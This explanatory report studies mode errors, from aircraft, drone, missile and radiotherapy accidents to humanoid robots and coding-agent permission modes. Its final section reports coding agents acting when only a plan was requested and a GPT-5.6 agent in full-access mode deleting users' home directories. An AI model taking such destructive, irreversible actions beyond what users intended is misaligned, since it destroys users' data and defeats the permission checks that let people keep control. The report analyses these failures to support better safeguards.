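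Virgin Galactic and the NTSB drew different conclusions from the same facts. The company named the copilot's early unlocking as the probable cause and the lack of an automatic block as a contributing one. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error, which "set the stage" for what the copilot did. Board members debated whether to include his action in the probable cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Blames “Single-Point Error” In Spaceship Two Crash*. One member, Robert Sumwalt, pointed out that engineers would never accept a mechanical system in which one failure could destroy the craft, and asked why they should accept such a failure in a person.

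Virgin Galactic took over the programme and added what it called an automatic mechanical inhibit, which prevents the crew from unlocking or locking the feather during safety-critical phases of flight. By July 2015 the company had announced that the device was in place (Davis, 2016). The device is an interlock, and it is also a context check because it depends on the phase of flight. But if it failed to release, the crew could not raise the tail for the return.

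The company also put a warning in the checklist. Alsbury's announcement had given Siebold half a second to object, and the company then required a challenge and response before anyone could move the handles.

### Air Canada 621: one lever for arming and deploying

Ground spoilers are panels on an airliner's wings that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. On the DC-8, lifting a lever armed the spoilers to rise automatically after touchdown. Pulling the same lever back raised them at once, even in the air, if the landing gear was down.

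Air Canada's manual told crews to arm the spoilers at about 1,000 feet or higher. Captain Peter Hamilton knew of a DC-8 on which a stray voltage had raised the armed spoilers in flight, a fault the manufacturer had since corrected. When he was flying, he normally had First Officer Donald Rowland skip arming the spoilers and pull the lever once the aircraft was on the ground. On July 5, 1970, as they approached Toronto, they agreed that Rowland would instead arm the spoilers just before touchdown.

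Hamilton said "O.K." about 60 feet above the runway. Rowland pulled the lever instead of lifting it, which the Canadian Board of Inquiry (1971) attributed to force of habit. Within two seconds Hamilton had shouted "No", Rowland had apologised, and the aircraft was dropping. Hamilton applied full power and raised the nose, but the aircraft hit the runway descending at about 18 feet per second. The Board described 10 feet per second as close to the landing gear's capacity. The impact tore off an engine and part of the wing that formed the floor of a fuel tank. The crew did not know this and climbed to 3,100 feet to try again. Three explosions broke up the right wing, and all 109 people on board died.

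Rowland's action was a slip, and nothing in the aircraft stopped it from taking effect. Two manuals falsely stated that a mechanism kept the lever from reaching the "extend" position in flight, and Air Canada's ground instructors did not know that a pilot could deploy the spoilers in the air. One captain had found this out in February 1969, when someone moved the lever back at high altitude over Jamaica and the aircraft began to descend faster. He told the ground school, but the instructors apparently still did not know when Flight 621 crashed. The lever had also become easier to pull. It took 70 to 90 pounds of force on an earlier version of the DC-8, but 45 pounds or less on most of the later aircraft that investigators tested.

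The Board called the lever a design defect and recommended, at a minimum, a gate that a pilot would have to open with a separate movement. It preferred a control that did nothing in flight. It noted that the automatic system already sensed when the main wheels were spinning, and saw no reason why the manual lever didn't depend on the same signal. A gate protects well against a knock or a careless tug, but Rowland was carrying out a practised routine. If he had opened a gate after every landing with Hamilton, he might have opened it at 60 feet too. A lever that worked only with the wheels spinning would have had no effect in the air, whether he moved it by accident or as part of his routine.

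The FAA first ordered a warning placard in the cockpit and a new operating limitation, according to US Deadly Events' *1970 — July 5, Air Canada Flight 621 Plane Crash near Toronto, Canada*. A placard can correct a pilot who thinks it is safe to raise the spoilers in flight, but Rowland did not intend to raise them. Physical protection apparently came only after another DC-8 crashed at New York's Kennedy airport in 1973. The evidence for that sequence is weak because it comes from a photo caption by Cardin, but the FAA's first order, as US Deadly Events describes it, did not include a lock.

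The Board also found that the manual's procedure would probably have saved the aircraft even with the same slip, because at 1,000 feet the crew would have had time to push the lever forward again. Hamilton moved the command to the last seconds of the approach, which gave a stray voltage less time to do harm but left no time to correct a mistake.

### Nogales: a camera setting that cut off the fuel

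US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator B drone along the Mexican border from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
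|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

On April 25, 2006, a drone pilot's console froze, and he transferred control to the camera operator's console. Its lever was in the middle, where camera operators usually left it to hold the iris setting. After the transfer, that same position shut off the fuel. The engine stopped without the pilot touching the lever, and the drone crashed within 100 yards of a house.

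The pilot made a mode error by leaving a lever alone. The checklist required him to match the levers before transferring control, but he was in a hurry and did not use it, according to NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). Most of his drone experience was on the older Predator A, which had no such lever to match. He had 27 hours on the Predator B, and his training had not included the exercise on handing over control in flight.

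The pilot could still have saved the aircraft. About two minutes passed between the transfer and the loss of all data from the drone, and the engine normally restarts automatically once the lever is forward. But every fault triggered the same warning tone, and a technician thought it meant the loss of a satellite link. The pilot saw the drone losing height but didn't know why. He and the technician decided to switch off the ground transmitter so that the drone would begin its automatic procedure for a lost link. That procedure begins with a climb, which was impossible without an engine.

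Seven years before the SpaceShipTwo accident, the NTSB still put the operator's omission first, naming the pilot's failure to use the checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. But its recommendations focused on the machine. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the agency traced the danger to one lever having two functions and told Customs and Border Protection to have the manufacturer make inadvertent shutdowns impossible. The same thing had happened to a closely related drone flown by the US Coast Guard in July 2004, but that crew had restarted the engine.

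After the crash, someone proposed a change that would block the transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not assess the proposal because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer had not released the design details. Such an interlock only has to compare the positions of two levers a few feet apart, and needs no information about weather, terrain or the pilot's intentions.

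A block of this kind would not have saved another Predator that crashed in Nevada that August. Its pilot meant to raise the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Putting a guard on the engine switch or giving it a different shape might have prevented the mistake.

### Patriot: an order to get ready

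The US Army's Patriot system fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

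During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the US finding that the crew had acted within its procedures after the jet's identification equipment failed. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

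On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target on the screen, so making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

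The tactical director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. His order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, so this was a mode error passed on by voice. The standby rule had created the conditions for this error. It was supposed to add a human decision before each shot, but it tied that decision to a command whose name suggests preparation, and no separate step to authorise firing followed.

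This explanation depends heavily on Hawley, who warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode and is not a neutral witness. The military's published summary gave much less detail. According to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it attributed the shootdown to misidentification by two Patriot batteries and to violations of launch procedure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

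Afterwards the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. The Army later added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's identifications. According to Hawley, similar errors still occurred during tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

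### Therac-25: the command was right and the machine missed it

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Electron treatment used a weak beam that magnets spread out. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger beam, which struck a metal target before it reached the patient. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so two computer scientists assembled the standard account from public documents.

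*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two radiation overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electrons before starting the beam. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished editing within that time, the software registered only part of the change. It moved the X-ray target out of the way but left the beam at X-ray strength, while the screen showed the electron treatment she had asked for.

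Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The final command was correct and became dangerous only because it arrived while the machine was still acting on the previous one. Practised operators were more likely than beginners to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

The Therac-25 had no hardware interlock to stop the beam when the software was wrong. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but independent protective circuits shut off its beam, so the fault hurt nobody and went unnoticed. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer used software instead of those circuits. Its first safety analysis then left the software out, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. Scaled Composites similarly relied on its pilots to keep the feather locked but left pilot error out of its analysis.

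Software checks were not enough, because they could fail too. In the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, the program was supposed to verify the position of the turntable that carried the target. Whether it ran this check depended on a counter, where zero meant no check was needed. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it regularly returned to zero by itself. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the program skipped the check.

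In February 1987 the Therac-25's manufacturer announced changes that included a hardware shutdown circuit. Leveson and Turner explain that the circuit detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software has done. It does not depend on which treatment the operator selected or whether the program read that selection correctly. Decades later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

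Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as ones that omit a situation the software must handle, rather than from coding errors like these. The Patriot shootdown is closer to that pattern, since the system did what its automatic mode required.

### What would have stopped each command

These accidents called for different remedies:

| Accident | Would a different control have helped? | Would a context check have helped? |
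|---|---|---|
| SpaceShipTwo | Probably not, since the copilot meant to unlock the tail | Yes, by blocking the handles until Mach 1.4 |
| Air Canada 621 | Probably, with separate levers for arming and deploying | Yes, by blocking the lever until the wheels were spinning |
| Nogales Predator | Yes, with a fuel lever that did nothing else | Yes, by comparing the two consoles before the transfer |
| Patriot | Yes, with a separate command to fire | Doubtful, since the radar data showed a missile |
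| Therac-25 | No, since the operator had already corrected the slip | Only if it did not rely on the faulty software |

Where a context check would have worked, it would have had to test only a speed, the rotation of a wheel or the position of a lever. The Air Canada jet and the Predator's consoles already measured the relevant values. The engineers could state each condition in a sentence because they knew exactly when the command was dangerous.

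In the Patriot case, a check that compared the order with the radar picture would have approved the shot, because the picture was wrong. A check protects against a bad command only if it uses information that isn't subject to the same error. For the Patriot crews, that might have been a second sensor or another unit's view of the same airspace. The Therac-25's shutdown circuit was independent in this way because it measured the radiation directly.

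Someone had recognised the danger before most of these accidents. Scaled's engineers knew what early unlocking would do, a captain had seen the DC-8's spoilers work in flight, the Coast Guard had lost an engine in the same way, and Hawley had written his warning 11 years before the shootdown. Such warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and organisations receive many that come to nothing. But these described a specific command and its effect, which is enough for an engineer to test whether the machine would carry it out.

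## How do robots run by learned policies fail in the wrong mode?

It is harder to state when a command is dangerous for a humanoid robot with a learned policy than for the DC-8 or SpaceShipTwo, because the policy depends on conditions that held throughout its training, and there may be no complete list of them. The operator often has to make sure those conditions hold.

### Commanding a humanoid

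The H1 is a full-size humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Its operator uses a remote control with joysticks and buttons, and selects most modes by pressing two buttons together. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, which comes from Unitree's German distributor, lists these modes:

| Mode | What the robot does | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | Its motors stop and the joints swing freely | L2 + Y |
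| Damping | Its motors stop driving the joints but resist movement | L2 + B |
| Ready | Moves slowly into the posture it needs before walking | L2 + Up |
| Motion | Follows the joysticks | R2 + X |
| Standing | Stands still, but takes steps if something unbalances it | START |
| Seating | Lowers itself onto a chair | L2 + Left |
| Dance | Performs a dance with its whole body | L1 + Y |
| Debug | Stops its built-in motion program so that a developer's software can command the joints | L2 + R2 |

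Requiring two buttons keeps a stray touch from selecting a mode, but an operator can still confuse one combination with another. Pressing Y while holding SELECT makes the robot wave, while holding L1 makes it dance, and while holding L2 removes all torque. The manual lists the L2 combination only under damping mode, however, so it may do nothing while the robot is walking. START allows a true mode error because one press stops the robot and the next sets it walking again.

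The manual's start-up procedure has a fixed order:

1. Hang the robot by its shoulders from a protective frame, switch it on, and wait until 30 seconds after the ankles reach their limit.
2. Press L2 + B for damping, then L2 + Up for the ready posture.
3. Lower the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is steady.
4. Press R2 + X for motion mode. The robot starts marching in place.
5. Press START to make it stand, and then remove the rope.

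The fourth step depends on a condition that the operator is responsible for in the third. The operator must also hold the robot from behind if it starts from a chair, choose a wide, stable seat, and watch both batteries, because the robot falls if either runs out. The software may also test some of these conditions, but the procedure doesn't rely on those tests.

Unitree's smaller humanoid, the G1, enforces part of the order of its mode changes. According to Unitree, it accepts the debug command only in damping or zero torque mode, an interlock that prevents the command from cutting off the motion program in mid-stride. The robot's light strip shows orange for damping and purple for zero torque, but the list of colours has no separate entries for walking and running.

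Developers can also command the G1 from a program. *Unitree G1* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that the interlock blocks a "stand up" command unless a damping command came first, but the command may still return a success code. A program that relies on that code will then record the wrong mode. The guide also warns that a developer's joint commands can reach the robot while its built-in controller is running, and that the robot may try to carry out both sets of commands at once. It recommends a gate that makes this impossible.

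### The robot on the crane

*'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes a video of an H1 robot hanging from a crane. The 104-pound robot flails until the apparatus crashes to the ground, narrowly missing nearby technicians. The robot belonged to REK, a company developing fighting robots that people steer through virtual-reality headsets. Cix Liv of REK blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

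Liv's statement is the only account of the cause. Nobody has independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt because Liv had asked people to make it go viral to pay for repairs. Ngo mentions another H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory two months earlier, which makes the behaviour more believable but doesn't confirm Liv's explanation.

If Liv is right, this was a context mismatch, since the team ran the policy on purpose. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, instead classes the event as a malfunction. A count of operator errors based on entries like this one would leave the event out.

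The H1's normal start-up procedure also begins with the robot hanging from a frame, powered on. A test of whether the robot tolerates a single error would therefore have to include giving the command to start walking before its feet are on the ground.

### Why a policy might thrash in the air

Liv named the condition that caused the thrashing but not the mechanism. The explanation below is an inference from how engineers build such policies.

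Engineers usually train a walking policy in simulation, rewarding it for keeping a robot upright on a floor. *Embrace Collisions* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) notes that earlier humanoid research assumed the robot touches its environment only with its feet and hands. That assumption does not hold for a robot hanging by its shoulders.

The policy may also have no direct reading of whether its feet are on the ground. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* describes a common arrangement with two networks. The "actor" is the policy that will run on the robot, and it receives only what the real sensors provide. The "critic" helps to train the actor and also receives facts from the simulator, including foot contact. The actor has to infer contact from its other readings, and if every training example involved a floor, it had little reason to learn what hanging looks like. REK's policy may have worked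 differently, but with this design the thrashing could develop as follows:

1. The robot sways on the rope, and its balance sensor reports a tilt.
2. The policy outputs the joint positions that would correct this tilt on the ground, for example by pressing down with the toes or taking a step.
3. The foot meets no floor, so the leg swings through the air and the tilt remains. The moving leg may also make the body sway more.
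4. The next observation combines the tilt with leg positions and speeds that never occurred in training, so nothing guarantees a sensible output.
5. The policy outputs another correction, which is larger if the tilt has grown, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

A simple model shows why a controller that steadies a robot on the floor can shake it in the air. Let *x* be the tilt, and let the controller apply a correction of *k* times *x* at each step. If *g* is the effect of one unit of correction on the body, the next tilt is

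*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *gk*) *x*ₜ.

If *gk* is 0.5 on the floor, a tilt of 10 degrees falls to 5 degrees after one step and 2.5 degrees after two. If the corrections have no effect, *gk* is 0, and the tilt stays at 10 degrees while the motors keep working against it. If the swinging legs push the body the wrong way, so that *gk* is −0.2, the tilt grows to 12 degrees, then 14.4, and passes 60 degrees after ten steps, with the correction growing in proportion. These numbers are only illustrative, and a neural network's response isn't linear, but the same controller with the same *k* produces all three outcomes.

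The developers' guide to the G1 describes a milder case of failed corrections. A program can hold the robot's arms straight out in front while the walking policy controls the legs, and the policy has no information about how the program is controlling the arms. The weight of the arms pulls the robot forward, so the policy takes a step to recover, but the arms are still out and the robot is still unbalanced. According to *Unitree G1*, the robot shuffles forward indefinitely until someone rebalances or releases the arms. Its movements do not become more violent, so this case supports the third step of the explanation but not the fifth.

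### Wrong motions at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Wrong commands have also caused problems for robots without learned walking policies. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks such as driving a car, opening a door and cutting a hole in drywall. The University of Bonn entered Momaro, which had two arms and four legs ending in wheels. Its operators steered some movements directly and triggered others from a set of prepared motions.

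Momaro came fourth in the contest, after completing seven of the tasks in 34 minutes on its first run. On the second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018), in *NimbRo Rescue*, write that a better interface could have prevented this, and admit that their interfaces "were not designed to protect against dangerous operator commands". They add, citing other teams' reports, that operator mistakes caused failures for many teams, but they give no count. Their own crew had regularly rehearsed entire runs for only about two weeks.

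In Momaro's first run, the operators started the prepared cutting motion while the robot was badly aligned with the wall. Because of this context mismatch, the tool missed part of the material. The operators noticed during the cut, and one of them finished the task by moving the arm upwards and breaking the drywall. They had time to do this because the motion was slow and they were watching it.

In a later laboratory test, Momaro had to join two water hoses. Its operators disabled the software that detects when the robot is about to hit itself, because it might have kept the gripper fingers from coming close enough together. In one of 11 attempts, the operator drove the right arm into the robot's base, which ended the trial. A check that ignored the fingers but still covered the arms and base might have allowed the task and prevented the collision.

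For future versions, Schwarz and colleagues planned to anticipate likely operator mistakes. They also suggested that Momaro could pause automatically when it detects a situation nobody planned for. A pause suits this robot because it was designed with four legs partly to make falls unlikely.

### Starting the next step too early

Some newer policies carry out a multi-step task from a single instruction. Because the operator doesn't command each step, a robot can perform a correct step at the wrong time even when the instruction was right. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with two robot arms that shared a table with a person. They recorded 10,563 demonstrations in which human operators controlled the arms, and trained two existing models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on some of them.

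In one task, the person lifts the objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. In another, the robot lifts a cup and a bowl off a tray while the person lays a napkin underneath. The researchers call it a precondition violation when the robot starts its next step before the person has finished theirs, or works on the wrong shelf or tray. They found these failures most often in tasks that the person and the robot had to do together.

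The better model, π0.5, succeeded in 95 percent of 20 trials with the trays but only 45 percent with the shelves. The failures also include dropped objects and collisions, so at most 55 percent of the shelf trials violated a precondition. When the timing was right, the robot reached its next target an average of 2.5 seconds after the person finished at the shelf and 4.6 seconds after the person finished at the tray.

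In early training demonstrations of tasks where a person points at an object, the person pointed immediately after the instruction. As a result, the trained policy began to move before anyone had pointed. Varying the delay before the gesture from zero to 30 seconds fixed this, and the policy would then wait for as long as four minutes.

The fix caused a new failure when no person was present. A policy trained only on demonstrations with a person waited for a gesture, even though the instruction already specified where to put the bread. Adding demonstrations without a person solved this. Like a context check, a learned condition can therefore fail by starting the robot when it should wait or by keeping it waiting unnecessarily.

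It is hard for designers to block a premature step from outside the policy. Song and colleagues trained the policies on instructions for the whole task, not on a list of steps. The network switches between steps internally, so there is no separate command for an interlock to stop or a display to show. An outside check would have to identify the step from the robot's movements or the scene.

### Stopping is also a mode

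A robot that stops in response to one of these failures can still cause harm. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators of the HABIT arms paused when their human partner reached into the same space, and the policy trained on those demonstrations frequently collided with the person. After the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back instead, π0.5 avoided a collision in all 92 recorded conflicts across two tasks.

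An arm bolted to a table stays up when it stops, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to balance, so it needs power and a working controller just to stand still. The H1's emergency stop is L2 + B, the combination for damping, and the robot lowers itself slowly to the ground. Switching off the G1's built-in controller makes the robot go limp, and it will fall and damage itself unless a frame is holding it.

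Each way of stopping is safe in some places and dangerous in others:

| State | Where it is suitable | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | Hanging from a frame or lying down | Standing without support |
| Damping | Hanging, or standing with clear floor all round | Standing over a person or at the top of a staircase |
| Standing and balancing | On firm ground with enough battery | Hanging in the air, or when someone is trapped against the robot |
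| Sitting | In front of a wide, stable chair | With no chair behind it |

The H1 can also move in standing mode, because it takes steps when something disturbs its balance. People who grab the robot to hold it in place could make it walk.

Emergency stops also work differently across robots. AgiBot's *Motion Mode Switching*, which covers the company's X2 humanoid, lists a soft emergency stop as a use for zero torque mode, while Unitree's robots use damping. On Unitree's R1 humanoid, the operator has to hold the emergency-stop buttons for more than five seconds, according to MYBOTSHOP's *R1 User Manual*. That delay protects against an accidental fall, but it also leaves anyone within reach of the arms at risk for longer.

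Agility Robotics built a more gradual stop into its humanoid robot Digit. In this "category 1" stop, the robot comes to a controlled halt before cutting power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. The motors stay powered until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This works only if the battery, motors and balance controller still work, and a fault in any of them may be the reason for the stop.

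*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that the company's newer model, Digit 5, can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself into a seated position when its sensors detect a person. Agility's chief technology officer said the choice depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. The robot must therefore assess its context before it stops, and an error in that assessment could put it on the floor where someone is about to step.

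### The incidents of 2026

Humanoids injured or endangered people in several widely shared videos in 2026, but the public accounts do not establish that a wrong command was the cause. At a demonstration in China's Xinjiang region, a G1 spun round and kicked a child in the stomach, though the child was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If they are right, the robot performed a normal kick with a child in reach. Someone may have started the routine too close to the crowd, or the child may have moved closer after it began.

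During a test in Shaoxing on September 7, a robot kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand, and the operator dodged a second kick. The developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, according to *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Either cause would make this an uncommanded change rather than an operator error. The incident also shows that when a robot's only emergency stop is on the remote, one kick can leave the operator unable to stop it.

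Accounts of the Haidilao dance still conflict, and the account of the crane incident depends on what the robot's owner said. The SpaceShipTwo investigators could time the copilot's actions to within half a second because they had recordings from the flight. To tell whether a humanoid received a wrong command or malfunctioned, investigators would need a similar record of each button press, the mode that followed and the sensor readings at the time. The published accounts of these robot incidents include no such record.

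## How do software agents come to act in a mode the user did not intend?

Coding agents usually leave a better record than the humanoids did, because a session log lists the user's instructions and the commands the agent ran. Judging from these logs and users' own accounts, the failures seem to vary considerably. Some users had left the agent in a mode with no checks. Others had asked only for a plan, but the agent acted anyway. In other cases, the agent had suitable permissions but used them on the wrong machine or database.

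### From planning to no checks

A coding agent often works on the user's own computer, where it can run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Its permission mode fixes which actions it may take without asking. The table compares Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, with Codex, as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Permission modes*:

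| Kind of mode | Name in Claude Code | What runs without asking the user | Nearest setting in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Plan | Reading files and some exploratory commands | Read-only |
| Ask each time | Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | Read-only, if the user approves requests one by one |
| Accept edits | Accept edits | Edits in the project folder, and commands there that move, copy or delete files | Ask for approval |
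| Automatic review | Auto | Edits in the project folder, and other actions that a second model approves | Auto-review |
| No checks | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Full access |

Coding agents use similar names for modes with different permissions. Codex's "ask for approval" mode edits project files and runs routine local commands without asking, and stops only before it uses the internet or reaches outside the project. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits and commands. A developer who switches products is like the Predator pilot who had learned on the older drone. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode refuses any action that would otherwise need approval, but is easy to mistake for a permissive mode. Settings also change quickly. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 OpenAI had removed Codex's "full-auto" option and retired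 its "untrusted" approval policy, both of which were still in its documentation in May.

OpenAI explains that Codex users choose a mode by name, from a menu under the input box or with the command /permissions. In the desktop app, full access appears in the menu only after the user enables it in the settings, and the user must still select it. In a terminal, Claude Code users press Shift+Tab to move to the next mode in a fixed cycle, and a status line shows the new mode, such as "plan mode on".

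### One key press too many

New terminal sessions of Claude Code now start in auto mode unless someone has set a different default. Suppose a user wants a plan for tidying a project, presses Shift+Tab a few times and types "get rid of the log files we no longer need". The number of presses decides what that sentence does:

| Presses | Mode | What the instruction leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Auto | The agent tries to delete the files, and a second model may block it |
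| 1 | Manual | The agent asks before deleting anything |
| 2 | Accept edits | The agent deletes files in the project folder without asking |
| 3 | Plan | The agent proposes what to delete |
| 4 | Auto, or bypass permissions if the user made it available at launch | The second model reviews the deletion, or nobody does |

The user needed three presses to reach plan mode. A fourth press is a slip, and the next instruction is a mode error, because in plan mode the same instruction would have produced only a proposal. Claude Code does not ask for confirmation when the cycle reaches auto mode. If bypass permissions mode is available, it comes between plan and auto in the cycle, so a user going from plan to auto has to pass through it.

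The status line is the main protection against a miscount. Airline pilots who had just selected a mode did not look at its label in about a third of cases, and developers may fail to check the status line at least as often.

The new default also changed which mode a user reaches with two presses. Two presses lead to plan mode in a session that starts in Manual mode, but to accept edits mode in one that starts in auto mode. A user with the old habit would therefore give the agent permission to edit and delete while expecting a plan. This is an inference from the documented order of the cycle, not a reported incident. Typing /plan before the request avoids the problem because it selects plan mode directly.

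Shift+Tab also approves a plan when the agent has finished one and is waiting for an answer, and the agent then starts editing. To leave plan mode without carrying out the plan, the user has to press Escape first. If the approval prompt appears just before the user presses Shift+Tab to change modes, the key press approves the plan instead, which is a mode error in Norman's strict sense.

Anthropic did guard against a different timing problem, similar to the Therac-25's. If a user changes modes while the second model is still reviewing an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the action would not have been reviewed in the new mode. It then asks the user about the action or, in "don't ask" mode, refuses it.

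### What the label leaves out

A user who reads the status line can still be wrong about what the agent may do. Claude Code lets users write "allow rules", which approve certain commands in advance and stay in a settings file between sessions. A rule for Python, for example, approves any command that starts a Python script, and a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The status line still shows "manual mode on" when that rule is in place.

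Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages, which permit nearly as much.

Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the second model can review the commands, and Claude Code restores them when the user leaves auto mode. A user with the Python rule who switches from auto to Manual therefore lets the agent's Python scripts run without review by either the second model or the user, even though the switch looks cautious.

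### Full access and the deleted home directories

Codex's full access mode removes the operating-system sandbox that confines the agent's commands to certain folders, along with the requests for approval. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* adds that the agent was doing a cleanup in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. A subordinate agent reportedly misread the variable $HOME and ran a command to delete Shumer's entire home directory. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted much of the contents.

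Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", and the deletions were most common when full access was on and Codex was running without the sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing $HOME, then mistakenly deleted $HOME itself.

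$HOME normally holds the location of the user's own files. Sottiaux's statement does not specify which step went wrong, but this sequence would fit it:

1. The agent sets $HOME to a temporary folder, so that a program it wants to test will leave its files there.
2. The test ends, and the agent issues a command to delete $HOME.
3. The command runs in a new shell, where the earlier change does not apply, so $HOME refers to the real home directory.
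4. The command deletes the user's files.

In this sequence, the variable acts as a hidden mode, much like the current directory. The agent itself made a mode error, and because it had full access, the error affected the disk.

Sottiaux called the deletion an honest mistake and wrote that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even when a user had turned the safeguards off, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). The company planned to change its instructions to the model, steer users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the software around the model. OpenAI therefore named the user's choice of mode as a condition of the accident but not as a sufficient excuse, similar to how the NTSB treated the copilot of SpaceShipTwo.

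It is less clear how the users came to be in full access mode. One Windows user had asked Codex to delete unneeded files in a project and lost about 700 GB from the main drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, this user accepted part of the blame and warned others to be careful with full access, which suggests the user had chosen it deliberately. But *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of press reports by the consultancy Renascence, states that OpenAI later removed a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally. If this second-hand account is right, some users may never have chosen the mode.

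Not every loss involves full access. A later post in the same thread describes a Mac whose Documents folder emptied in September 2026, on the day its owner first used Codex. In the session log, the sandbox was limited to Codex's own subfolder and no command deleted the documents. The cause could have been a fault in the app or something unrelated to Codex, so a safer permission mode might not have helped.

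### How many people turn the checks off

Claude Code often runs without permission checks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass permissions mode, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 62% counts people who dropped all checks together with people who dropped one type of prompt, so it does not show how many have ever dropped all checks. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. The 25% does not separate those sessions from sessions on a personal laptop, so it is not an error rate. Anthropic published both figures in an announcement that promoted auto mode as the safer choice, partly because auto mode's reviewer had caught more dangerous commands than human testers had.

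Even so, a quarter of sessions is far too many to treat bypass mode as exceptional. A test for single-error tolerance has to cover what one careless instruction can do in that mode.

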